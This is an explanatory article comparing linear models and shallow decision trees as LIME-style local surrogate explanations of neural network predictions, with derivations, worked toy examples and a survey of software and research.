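# Decision trees and linear models as local explanations of neural network predictions

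## How a black-box prediction is explained with a simple local model

A neural network computes a prediction from an input, such as a sentence, an image or a row of a table, using thousands to billions of numerical parameters. Looking at those parameters rarely tells a person why the network gave a particular answer. One common remedy leaves the network unchanged and builds a second, much simpler model, called a local surrogate, that imitates it only for inputs close to the one in question. A person reads the surrogate as an account of what the network does around that input. The method treats the network as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for any other classifier.

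Most local surrogates are linear models, which give each feature one weight and add the weights up. The main alternative is a shallow decision tree, which applies a few yes/no tests to single features and ends in a fixed prediction. The two can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, even for a two-word sentence.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), the method that made local surrogates popular. Nearly all later work on the subject starts from this procedure.

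### From one input to a set of weighted copies

LIME begins by choosing features that a person can recognise. A text network usually works on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME gives the surrogate an interpretable representation of the sentence instead. This is a row with one entry per distinct word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. For an image, each entry stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME either keeps (1) or paints over (0). For a table, LIME divides each numerical column into bins (quartiles by default) and writes 1 where an altered copy falls into the same bin as the original row. In all three cases, the instance being explained is a row of ones.

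The choice of features limits what any surrogate, linear or tree, can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a rule that no list of present and absent patches can express. The explanation also depends on how features are removed. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, took a photograph that an image network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability and painted over every patch but one. The network still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% when they filled each covered patch with its own average colour, but its two most probable classes were other breeds when they used solid black.

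LIME next samples altered copies of the input. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the program by default draws the number of distinct words to delete, with every number from one up to all of them equally likely. It then draws that many words at random and deletes them everywhere they occur. A typical copy therefore lacks about half of the original's distinct words, which makes it less similar to the original than the word "local" might suggest. The default number of copies is 5,000 for text and tables and 1,000 for images, according to the documentation of the official LIME package for Python.

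The program then runs the black box on each copy and records the output, which for a classifier is usually the probability of one class. This is the slow part. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network. The time needed doesn't affect the choice between a linear model and a tree as the surrogate, since both can learn from the same copies and recorded outputs.

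Finally, LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original. It uses an exponential kernel, a function that equals 1 at the original and falls towards 0 with distance. With the default settings for text, a copy missing half of its words has a weight of about 0.50, and one missing nine in ten has a weight of about 0.02. The weighted set of copies is called the neighbourhood.

### The objective

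Fitting the surrogate means solving one minimisation problem:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

Here *x* is the instance, *f* the black box, and *g* a candidate surrogate from a family *G* of simple models. The result, ξ(*x*), is the explanation. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in the neighbourhood, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues put to use, the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

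$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each altered copy appears twice, as *z* in the form that the black box reads and as *z′* in ones and zeros. *D* is a distance, such as the cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width: a small σ confines the fit to copies very like the original. (The software takes the square root of this exponential, as Sokol and Flach point out, so the same σ means a somewhat wider neighbourhood in the code than in the formula.)

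The objective does not require a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues name both linear models and decision trees as possible choices of *G*. They suggest measuring complexity by the number of non-zero weights in a linear model and by the depth of a tree. Depth is the largest number of questions between the top of the tree and a leaf, the end point that holds a prediction. The number of leaves, which is at most 2^*k* for a tree of depth *k*, can also serve as a complexity measure.

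These measures have different units. A linear model with two weights and an intercept has three numbers to read, while a full tree of depth 2 has three questions and four predictions. *LIMETREE* (2025), a journal article on a later version of Sokol and Flach's method, puts the measures on a common scale by dividing each by its maximum. For *d* present/absent features, the linear score is the share of nonzero weights, and the tree score is either the depth divided by *d* or the number of leaves divided by 2^*d*. The common scale does not establish that a reader finds a tree at half its maximum depth as easy as a linear model with half its weights nonzero.

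### Fitting the linear surrogate

A linear surrogate has the form *g*(*z′*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z′*₁ + … + *w*_d*z′*_d. The usual way to find the weights is weighted ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,\bigl(y_i-g(z'_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j}w_j^2$$

where *y*ᵢ is the black box's output on copy *i*, πᵢ is the weight of that copy, and λ sets how strongly the second term pulls the weights towards zero. The solution is a single matrix calculation with no search. Mardaoui and Garreau observe that the default λ = 1 hardly matters, because the first term grows with the 5,000 copies and the second only with the few dozen words in a document. In practice the result is close to ordinary weighted least squares.

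Ridge regression shrinks weights but leaves nearly all of them nonzero, so the explanation of a 200-word document would have 200 entries. The lasso, which *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) lists as the common alternative, penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The original LIME algorithm uses the lasso only to select features. It relaxes the penalty until *K* features have entered the model, then discards the shrunken weights and refits those *K* features by least squares. The complexity penalty Ω is therefore zero for up to *K* features and infinite for more.

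### Fitting the tree surrogate

Trees have no such direct solution. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-complete (*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, 2025), so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Practical methods build the tree one split at a time, choosing a good split at each step. The standard one is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

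CART starts with all copies in one group and predicts their weighted average. For every feature it tries dividing the group in two, for instance into copies with and without the word "good", gives each half its own average, and computes the squared error that remains:

$$\sum_{i\in S_0}\pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y_0)^2+\sum_{i\in S_1}\pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y_1)^2$$

*S*₀ and *S*₁ are the two halves, and ȳ₀ and ȳ₁ are their weighted averages. CART keeps the split with the smallest remaining error and repeats the search inside each half until it reaches a depth limit. *LIMETREE* instead adds splits until the loss falls to a level that the user has set.

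Each leaf of a tree surrogate for one class holds an average of probabilities, so the tree's predictions always stay between 0 and 1, while a linear surrogate's can fall outside that range. A tree can also split a raw numerical column wherever the error drops most, so tabular data does not need to be binned by quartile first. However, CART never revises an early split after making later ones. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists this greedy procedure as a source of suboptimal and unstable trees.

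### One example, both ways

Suppose a network scores sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) and reads the text "not good". Two words give only four possible copies, so a small table can show the whole neighbourhood. The network's scores are invented, and the fits are calculated from them with all four copies weighted equally.

| Words present | Network | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate, depth 2 |
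|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "good" alone | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| "not" alone | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

Least squares gives the linear surrogate 0.65 + 0.1 × good − 0.5 × not, which is off by 0.15 on each of the four outputs. The squared errors add up to 0.09, and the squared deviations of the outputs from their mean of 0.45 add up to 0.35. R², the share of the variance that the surrogate reproduces, is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.35, or about 0.74.

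In this sentence, adding "good" to "not" lowers the network's output from 0.3 to 0.1, while adding "good" to an empty text raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. The linear surrogate can give "good" only one weight, which is the average of −0.2 and +0.4, or +0.1. This weight is correct as an average, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that "good" pushed the score up in this sentence. In general, with equal sample weights and no penalty, the linear fit recovers each feature's Banzhaf value, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains. The Banzhaf value is a quantity from game theory that gives the average effect of adding the feature over all combinations of the others.

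CART compares two candidates for the first split. Splitting on "good" reduces the squared error only from 0.35 to 0.34, while splitting on "not" reduces it to 0.10. The tree therefore splits on "not" first, then on "good" in both branches at depth 2. Each leaf then holds exactly one of the four copies, so R² is 1. The path rule for the sentence, meaning the conditions from the top of the tree to its leaf, is: if "not" is present and "good" is present, predict 0.1. The neighboring leaf predicts 0.3 for "not" without "good", so the tree shows that adding "good" lowers the prediction when "not" is present.

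The tree's perfect score means little, because the tree has one leaf for each of the four possible inputs, and any lookup table of that size would do as well. A linear model with one extra term for the pair, 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.2 × not − 0.6 × (good and not), is also exact. If both surrogates may use only one feature, they give the same predictions. The lasso keeps "not", and the refit gives 0.7 − 0.5 × not, which matches the depth-1 tree and has an R² of 0.71. The two kinds of surrogate differ only when features interact and the tree is deep enough to represent the interaction.

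The positive sign also depends on the equal weights. Suppose each of the four copies counts once, but with the weight from LIME's default text kernel: 1 for the full sentence, about 0.5 for each single word and 0.0003 for the empty text. The linear fit becomes roughly 1.1 − 0.2 × good − 0.8 × not. Now "good" has the sign that fits the sentence, but the predicted "probability" for the empty text is 1.1, because that text has almost no influence on the fit. With such a narrow neighbourhood, the linear surrogate captures little more than the effect of deleting one word at a time. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same kind of reversal on a real document, where the weight of the word "came" changed from negative to positive as they widened the kernel. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

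The tree also becomes inexact for longer texts, because many different copies end up in the same leaf. *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for the Python library eli5, which includes its own version of LIME, explains a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) that assigns a message about kidney stones to a medical newsgroup with a probability of 0.995. The surrogate is a depth-2 tree that splits on the words "kidney" and "pain". Its leaf for copies with neither word predicts 0.66, but deleting only those two words from the message lowers the classifier's probability to just 0.89. The leaf averages over copies that lack both words and, in most cases, many others. A path rule thus describes a group of copies, and a reader who takes it for the result of one specific edit will be wrong by an amount the tree does not show.

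### What researchers and software use

The framework allowed decision trees from the start, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only sparse linear models in their experiments because they found these worked quite well for several black boxes. They suggested measuring how faithful several types of model are on the sampled copies and picking the best for each case, but left this to future work. Most later methods kept the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list fifteen methods in the LIME family, including their own. Ten fit some kind of linear model, and three use some form of decision tree.

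Software has probably reinforced the habit of using linear models as local explanations. The LIME package fits a ridge regression unless the user supplies another model, which must provide a list of coefficients. The decision trees in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for such models, have no coefficients, so they cannot be used as the replacement. Xplique, a library for explaining neural networks, also defaults to ridge regression. In the R language, the local model of the iml package is a penalised linear regression, according to the R Project. R-universe's *Package 'lime'* documents an R version of LIME that offers a tree, but only to select features.

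Some tools let the user choose the type of local model. In eli5, a user can swap in a small tree by setting one argument, as in the kidney-stone example. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) splits the whole procedure into interchangeable parts. Its worked example for tabular data trains a decision tree and explains the prediction by the rule along its path through the tree.

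MathWorks' *lime* function, available in MATLAB since release R2020b, offers both linear and tree surrogates, with the linear one as the default. Two of its design choices affect any comparison made with it. The user sets a number of important predictors, which is the number of features for a linear model but the maximum number of splits for a tree. In the "not good" example, a setting of 2 would allow the full linear surrogate but rule out the exact tree, which needs three splits. With two splits, CART splits first on "not" and then on "good" where "not" is absent, because that second split gives the largest gain. The resulting regression tree has an R² of 0.94, still above the linear 0.74, but its leaf for "not good" also holds the copy with "not" alone, and the path rule for that leaf omits "good". A tree that splits first on "good" and then on "not" where "good" is present has the same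 R² and gives "not good" its own leaf, but CART does not find it because "good" is the weaker first split. For classifiers, the function also fits surrogates to predicted labels, whereas the Python package fits them to probabilities. Outputs of 0.1 and 0.3 both have the label "negative", so a surrogate trained on labels cannot capture the difference between them that made the example interesting.

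### Two questions for the comparison

Whether a tree or a linear model makes the better local surrogate depends first on local fidelity, which is how closely each matches the black box's outputs in the neighbourhood while staying small enough for a person to read. R² is one measure of fidelity, though it and the alternatives all have faults. Fidelity can vary between tasks for the same kind of network. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, linear surrogates matched neural networks well for fault detection but poorly for predicting buildings' energy use. The study attributes the poor match to a strongly non-linear relation between building type and consumption.

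An explanation with a perfect R² may still be hard for a person to understand and use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin expected that lay readers might be most comfortable with a short list of weighted features. Within the year, they argued in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) that a linear explanation does not show which other inputs it applies to, whereas an if-then rule states its own conditions. A path rule from a decision tree has that form, although they found their rules through a separate search. They supported the argument with simulated users. The original LIME paper had already called for a more direct test, comparing different families of explanation, including decision trees, with real users.

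## What each model can approximate near an instance: theory

A linear surrogate's output is a tilted plane, while a tree surrogate's is flat steps with edges parallel to the feature axes. Local fidelity depends largely on which of these shapes the black box resembles within the neighbourhood, and for simple functions a short calculation can determine this. Unless other weights are given, the calculations below assume equally weighted copies spread evenly over the neighbourhood.

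### Smooth functions in small neighbourhoods

Let *f* be a smooth function, *x* the instance, and *u* a change to it no longer than a radius *r*. Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x+u)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot u+\tfrac12\,u^{\top}Hu+\dots$$

Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient, which lists the slope of *f* along each feature, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure curvature. The gradient term is of order *r* and the curvature term is of order *r*². A linear surrogate can reproduce the constant and gradient terms, so its error is of order *r*². If the gradient at *x* is not zero, then after squaring, the variance of *f* is of order *r*² and the unexplained variance is of order *r*⁴. The surrogate's 1 − R² therefore shrinks in proportion to *r*², and its R² tends to 1 as *r* goes to 0.

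The R² of a tree with a fixed number of leaves does not approach 1 as the neighborhood shrinks. Close to the instance, *f* is almost linear, and zooming in on a linear function changes only its scale. The tree therefore explains about the same share of the variance at every small radius, and this share stays below 1 because *f* still varies inside each leaf. The share can still be high. If *f* slopes along only one feature, the best tree with *L* leaves divides the range into *L* equal intervals and has an R² of 1 − 1/*L*², which is 0.94 for four leaves and 0.996 for sixteen.

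The function *f*(*x*) = *x*² around *x* = 1 shows both effects. The R² values below are for copies between 1 − *r* and 1 + *r*.

| Radius | Linear surrogate | Tree with four equal leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

The linear surrogate fits better at the two smaller radii, but the tree fits better at radius 2, where the neighbourhood includes the bottom of the curve and the slope changes sign. The condition on the gradient also matters. Around *x* = 0, the bottom of the same curve, the best line is flat and has an R² of 0 at every radius, while a tree with four leaves of equal width reaches 0.70.

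As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights of the linear surrogate approach the slopes of *f* at the instance. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a version of this for surrogates that match the slopes of *f* instead of its outputs. The weights of such a surrogate converge to the gradient, which is itself a common explanation of a prediction. A tree has no counterpart to this result, because its slope is zero inside every leaf.

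None of these results carries over directly to features that mark words or image patches as present or absent. The neighborhood around an instance can't be made arbitrarily small, because the smallest possible change removes a whole word or patch. Han and colleagues argue that fitting a model with present/absent inputs to a black box with continuous inputs is not true function approximation, because the two functions have different domains.

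Narrowing the kernel still has a comparable effect. As in the two-word example, copies that lack more than one word then hardly count, so for a text with *d* distinct words the fit depends on only *d* + 1 inputs: the original and the *d* single deletions. A linear surrogate with *d* weights and an intercept can match any black box on all *d* + 1 inputs. A tree of depth *k* can isolate only *k* of the single deletions, because each one must leave the original's path at a different question. The linear surrogate's advantage comes from using more words, since one restricted to *k* words does no better than the best tree of depth *k* in this limit.

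### Linear regions of ReLU networks

In neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the linear approximation is exact over a finite distance. A ReLU is either on, passing a positive input through unchanged, or off, replacing a negative input with zero. While no unit switches, every layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so the whole network is a linear function. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the inputs with the same on/off pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, called a linear region. The network is one linear function inside each region and, in general, a different one in neighboring regions. According to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), the property extends to networks with two common components,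 max-pooling and residual connections. Networks with smooth activation functions, or with the attention layers of language models, have no exact linear regions, so only the Taylor argument applies to them.

The exact result holds for the scores that the network computes for each class, before the last step turns them into probabilities. That step, the softmax, takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Within a linear region, Chu and colleagues write the full classifier as

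$$F(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat W x+\hat b)$$

where *Ŵ* and *b̂* are constant. The expression inside the brackets is linear in *x*, but the exponentials are not. With two classes, if the difference between the scores rises in equal steps from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the probability of the favoured class goes from 0.50 to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. The first step adds 0.38 and the last less than 0.02. No set of constant weights reproduces that, even though nothing inside the network has switched.

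LIME fits probabilities by default, so it loses some of the network's linearity. A user who has only probabilities can recover that linearity by taking the logarithm of the ratio of two class probabilities, which equals the difference between the two classes' scores and is linear within a region.

Chu and colleagues compared LIME with the exact linear functions on two small networks with ten hidden units each, using 600 test images per network. LIME's surrogates were close to the network that distinguishes ankle boots from bags but differed greatly from the one that distinguishes coats from pullovers. The comparison does not separate the error caused by the softmax from the error that arises when LIME's altered copies lie in different linear regions from the original.

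The second cause depends on how large the regions are. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits and measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest region boundary. Throughout training, the average distance multiplied by the number of units stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5. For a network with 192 units, the average distance is therefore between about 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single white pixel black moves the image by a distance of 1, more than a hundred times the average distance to a boundary, and painting over a whole patch moves it farther.

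In the much smaller networks that Chu and colleagues studied, about half of the sampled images shared a linear region with their nearest neighbour. Even that is only weak evidence about whether an image shares a region with a copy of itself that has several patches missing.

A network can remain nearly linear across many regions, because crossing a boundary usually switches a single unit, which may change the slope only slightly. The regions show where exact linearity ends, and the Taylor argument gives the rate at which the error grows only if the curvature is known. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that summing the gradient over an image patch can approximate LIME's weight for that patch, but that the gradient at the original image does not always give a satisfactory linear approximation of complicated functions. The output can rise and fall between the original image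 and the painted-over copy.

*LIPEx* (2023) uses linear regions to justify linear explanations for text. It argues that the network's embedding inputs are a linear function of variables that mark each word as present or absent, so a ReLU network that is locally linear in the embeddings is also locally linear in those variables. But deleting a word replaces its whole embedding with zeros. The argument doesn't establish that the network stays linear over so large a change, which has to be tested empirically.

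### A sum of ten features

The tree's worst case is a function to which many features contribute a little each. Take

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}$$

with the ten features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A linear surrogate with all ten weights is exact, so its R² is 1.

Each feature has a variance of 1/12, and the total is 10/12. CART's best first split cuts one feature at 0.5. The two halves then have averages that differ by 0.5, which removes 1/16 from the variance. As a share of the total, this is (1/16)/(10/12), or 0.075. Cutting the same feature a second time would remove only 1/64, so CART turns to a new feature at each level until it has used all ten. Down to that point, a tree of depth *k* has

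$$R^2=0.075\,k$$

A tree of depth 4, with 16 leaves, therefore reaches an R² of 0.30. At depth 10, it has 1,024 leaves and reaches 0.75. Reaching 0.90 requires depth 18 and 262,144 leaves.

A better search for splits would help only a little. Every leaf is a box, and the variance of *f* inside a box is the sum of its squared side lengths divided by 12. For a given volume, this sum is smallest when all ten sides are equal. So no tree with 16 leaves can have an R² above 1 − 16^(−1/5), or about 0.43, and an R² of 0.90 requires at least 100,000 leaves.

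Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove the general result behind this example. With unlimited data, a tree's squared error is the average variance of the function inside its leaves. They show that when the true function is a sum of smooth single-feature functions, the error falls very slowly as data accumulates, even if the splits were chosen with full knowledge of that function. They attribute this to averaging within leaves rather than to greedy splitting, because each leaf averages only its own samples and so cannot use a trend that runs through the whole space.

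Their simulations include the ten-feature sum, with forty irrelevant features and some noise added. When they used separate samples to choose the splits and to compute the leaf averages, the test error fell almost as the theory predicts, roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the sample size. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. A local surrogate is easier to fit because it can use as many noise-free copies as the available compute allows, so its limit is the number of leaves a person can read.

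Trees do better with present/absent features, because one split on such a feature removes all of its variance. For a sum of ten such features, each equally likely to be present or absent, a depth-*k* tree has an R² of *k*/10. Depth 4 therefore reaches 0.40, which is the highest R² possible for any tree with 16 leaves.

The comparison also changes if the linear surrogate must be short. LIME usually shows only a few features, and a linear surrogate with four weights explains 0.40 of the variance of either sum. This equals the tree's result on present/absent features and exceeds the tree's 0.30 on continuous features, and the reader has four weights and an intercept to look at instead of 16 leaves. To explain all the variance, the linear surrogate has to list all ten features, which takes eleven numbers. The main difference between the two models here is that each added feature adds one number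 to the linear surrogate but doubles the number of leaves in a full tree.

### Thresholds and interactions

A threshold in a single feature suits a tree. Suppose the black box gives 0 when a feature lies below a threshold and 1 when it lies above, and that a share *t* of the copies falls below. A tree with one split is exact. The best linear surrogate has

$$R^2=3t(1-t)$$

which is 0.75 when the threshold lies in the middle of the neighbourhood and 0.27 when 90% of the copies fall on one side. Shrinking the neighbourhood around the threshold does not help, because a step looks the same at every scale. A ReLU network cannot contain a true step, since its output is continuous. It can contain a very steep ramp, and then a linear surrogate does well only if the neighbourhood is narrower than the ramp.

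Interactions are the other hard case for a linear surrogate. The "not good" example was mild because each word also had its own effect. Exclusive-or has only an interaction. Its output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding a feature raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present, so the average effect is zero. With the four combinations weighted equally, the best linear surrogate predicts 0.5 everywhere and has an R² of 0. A tree of depth 2 has a leaf for each combination and an R² of 1. Most interactions are less extreme. For example, if the output is 1 only when both features are present, the linear R² is 0.67, and a tree with three leaves is exact.

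These numbers again depend on the neighbourhood. Suppose the instance has both features and the four combinations have the default text-kernel weights from the two-word example, which give the copy with neither feature almost no weight. The linear function 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is wrong only about that copy, so the linear R² for exclusive-or rises above 0.99. The linear weights correctly reflect that deleting either feature alone raises the output by 1, but not that deleting the other as well brings it back to 0.

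The same holds for continuous inputs. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) analyzes a small network that solves exclusive-or and divides the plane into three linear regions. A linear surrogate fitted within one region reproduces the network's score there exactly, although no linear function solves exclusive-or.

CART may not find an exact tree even when one exists. In exclusive-or with equal weights, splitting on either feature leaves two halves that both average 0.5, so the first split brings no gain. With only two features, CART still reaches the exact tree at the second level, whichever feature it splits on first. When the data also contain irrelevant features, splitting on a relevant one first brings no more gain than splitting on an irrelevant one, so the choice is arbitrary. If two features out of 20 matter, the first split uses one of them about one time in ten,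 and otherwise a depth-2 tree explains essentially nothing.

In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) describe when greedy trees avoid this problem. They code each present/absent feature as +1 or −1, spread the samples evenly over all combinations, and write the function as a weighted sum of products of features. CART does well if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ meets this condition because CART can find *x*₁ and *x*₂ from the first two terms, and the three-way product then adds only *x*₃. Exclusive-or is the single product *x*₁*x*₂, which adds two new features at once, so it does not meet the condition.

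The number of samples CART needs grows exponentially with the number of features when the condition fails, but only logarithmically when it holds and the weights have no special values that cancel. CART also needs many samples when the condition only barely holds. If the term *x*₁ in the passing example has a small weight α, the number of samples needed grows as 1/α². By contrast, a tree that minimises the error over all possible splits needs few samples in every case, if one can compute it.

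CART can fail even when the only features are two continuous, relevant ones. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) gives the example of a square divided into four equal squares, coloured like a chessboard. Every vertical or horizontal first cut leaves both colours equally common on each side, so CART places its first cut arbitrarily. Its next cuts go to the middle of the other axis, and the resulting depth-2 tree is almost always partly wrong. Forcing the first cut to the middle makes the tree exact. Methods that evaluate two levels of splits at once, such as the one in *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026), also find the exact tree for exclusive-or.

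Greedy splitting usually loses less accuracy than these constructed cases suggest. *Breiman meets Bellman* also compares CART with optimal trees of depth 3 on 16 classification data sets. The median gap in training accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, though on one data set CART reaches 57% and the optimal tree 89%. These trees were trained on labelled data rather than a black box's outputs, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much a better search would improve a tree surrogate.

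Sokol and colleagues illustrate the case for trees in their description of FAT Forensics, using the "two moons" data set, in which two classes form interlocking crescents in a plane. They chose a point near one arm of a crescent and fitted a linear surrogate and a tree to a black box's predictions around it. The black box's boundary there was almost vertical, at a horizontal position of about 0.25. The tree cut off the arm cleanly, but the linear surrogate drew a tilted boundary because of how the surrounding points were distributed.

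A vertical boundary is a threshold in one feature, so this is the most favourable case for a tree. A linear surrogate could also have followed the boundary easily, as the toolbox paper points out. According to the paper, different sample weights could have fixed the tilt, but weights that work in general are hard to find. The picture is therefore evidence more about sensitivity to the sampling than about what a linear model can approximate. It also shows only a single point and gives no fidelity score.

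### Whether trees lower approximation bias

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) make a more general claim for *Tilia*, a version of LIME with a decision tree as the surrogate. They expect it to be more faithful because a tree can approximate a nonlinear boundary with axis-aligned tiles, whereas a linear model has only a single plane. They argue that this reduces the local approximation bias, the error that remains even with unlimited samples.

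The claim holds for a tree with enough leaves, since small enough tiles can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but it does not hold in general for a tree of limited size. On a smooth function with a non-zero gradient, the linear surrogate's bias becomes a vanishing share of the variance as the neighbourhood shrinks, while the tree's bias remains a fixed share. On the ten-feature sum, the linear surrogate has no bias, and a tree of depth 4 leaves 70% of the variance unexplained. Tilia chooses a depth from 2 to 10 by cross-validation. Even at depth 10, a greedy tree would leave 25% of the variance unexplained, and its path rule would have ten conditions.

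The argument does show that trees can represent some functions that linear models cannot, and vice versa, so the better surrogate depends on which kind of function the black box is. In Tilia's experiments on tables, the black box was always a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. An average of step functions is another step function, and the edges of its steps are still parallel to the feature axes. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the Taylor argument gives no support for linear surrogates here. If a neighbourhood contains one such edge, a tree with a single split is exact and a linear surrogate has an R² of at most 0.75. Over a wider neighbourhood, many small steps can approximate a slope, and the tree's advantage may then shrink or disappear.

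Han and colleagues prove that an explanation which is accurate in one neighbourhood always has another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the black box and the whole family of surrogates. That distance is zero only when the black box belongs to the family. In that case a good method should recover the black box completely, and they recommend this as a test for choosing between methods. They applied the test to linear surrogates, but the theorem does not depend on the family. By this standard, the ideal black box is a small decision tree for a tree surrogate and a linear regression for a linear one, so a result on one kind of black box is weak evidence about the other.

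Neural networks are neither decision trees nor linear models, but some are much closer to linear than others. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to ReLU networks over whole data sets. The R² was 0.92 for a network that predicts medical insurance costs. It was about 0 for a network trained on the curve *x*·sin(*x*) between −4 and 4, because the curve is symmetric and the best line through it is flat. On California house prices, it was about 0.65 for districts with middle incomes and 0.29 for the poorest tenth. Fitting a line locally is easier. Between 0.5 and 1.5, a straight line fits *x*·sin(*x*) itself with an R² above 0.99. Eshbaugh did not fit any trees, so these results show how much room the linear surrogates left for improvement, but not whether trees would do better.

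A neural network can come to resemble a forest by becoming nearly piecewise constant. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, discuss experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of linear regions near the data dropped sharply late in training. The networks then had broad plateaus with narrow transitions between them. Hanin and Rolnick had seen no such drop, but they trained for only 20 passes through the data. On a plateau, a linear surrogate has little slope, and in a neighbourhood that reaches across a transition, it has to approximate something close to a step.

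The steps in such a network's output can have edges in any direction, unlike those of a forest, because each unit switches on a weighted sum of its inputs. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) relates ReLU networks to oblique trees, which split on weighted sums of features. CART splits on one feature at a time, so it has to approximate a slanted edge with a staircase. For a step along the diagonal of a square, where the output is 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, a depth-2 CART tree has an R² of 0.60 and a linear surrogate has 0.67. If the step instead runs through the middle of the square, parallel to an axis, the tree fits it exactly and the linear surrogate has an R² of 0.75.

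## What a reader can learn from coefficients and from a tree

Even when a linear surrogate and a tree match the black box equally well, some questions about a prediction are easy to answer from one but hard or impossible from the other.

### What the weights show

The sign of a weight gives the direction of a feature's effect, and the reader can rank features by the size of their weights. Evidence against the prediction is as visible as evidence for it. But a list of weights cannot show that one feature's effect depends on another, as the effect of "good" depends on "not" in "not good".

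*LIMETREE* illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and a tennis ball, divided into eight segments. The network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. LIME produces one list of weights per class. The ball has a large positive weight for "tennis ball" and a large negative weight for both breeds, while the dog's face has a large positive weight for both breeds. The two breed lists differ mainly in that one segment has a positive weight for the golden retriever and another has a negative weight for the Labrador. Sokol and Flach found it difficult to work out from these lists how the network tells the breeds apart.

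They also argue that separate surrogates for each class can contradict each other, so they fit one tree to all the classes instead. Ridge regression avoids part of this problem. Its weights are a linear function of the black box's outputs, and the class probabilities add up to 1, so each feature's weights add up to zero across the classes if all classes share the same copies and features. This isn't guaranteed when the lasso selects different features for different classes.

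A linear surrogate can show which deletions change the class and which words are enough to determine it, as well as each feature's influence. *LIMETREE* lists feature influence as the only kind of explanation that a linear surrogate offers, which is a fair description of what LIME displays. In the "not good" example, the linear surrogate with equal weights was 0.65 + 0.1 × good − 0.5 × not. If outputs below 0.5 count as negative, deleting "not" changes the class by raising the output from 0.25 to 0.75. With "not" present, the output is at most 0.25 whether or not "good" is present, so "not" alone is enough for the negative label. Both conclusions also hold for the network's own scores.

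### What a tree adds

Sokol and Flach derive six kinds of explanation from a surrogate tree: a drawing of the tree, importance scores for the features, the rule along a path from root to leaf, other cases in the same leaf, answers to what-if questions, and counterfactuals, which state a change that would alter the prediction. For the photograph, a tree of depth 2 splits first on whether the ball is visible. If it is, "tennis ball" is the most likely class. If the ball is covered, the two breeds are almost equally likely, with golden retriever slightly ahead if the dog's face is visible and Labrador slightly ahead if it is not.

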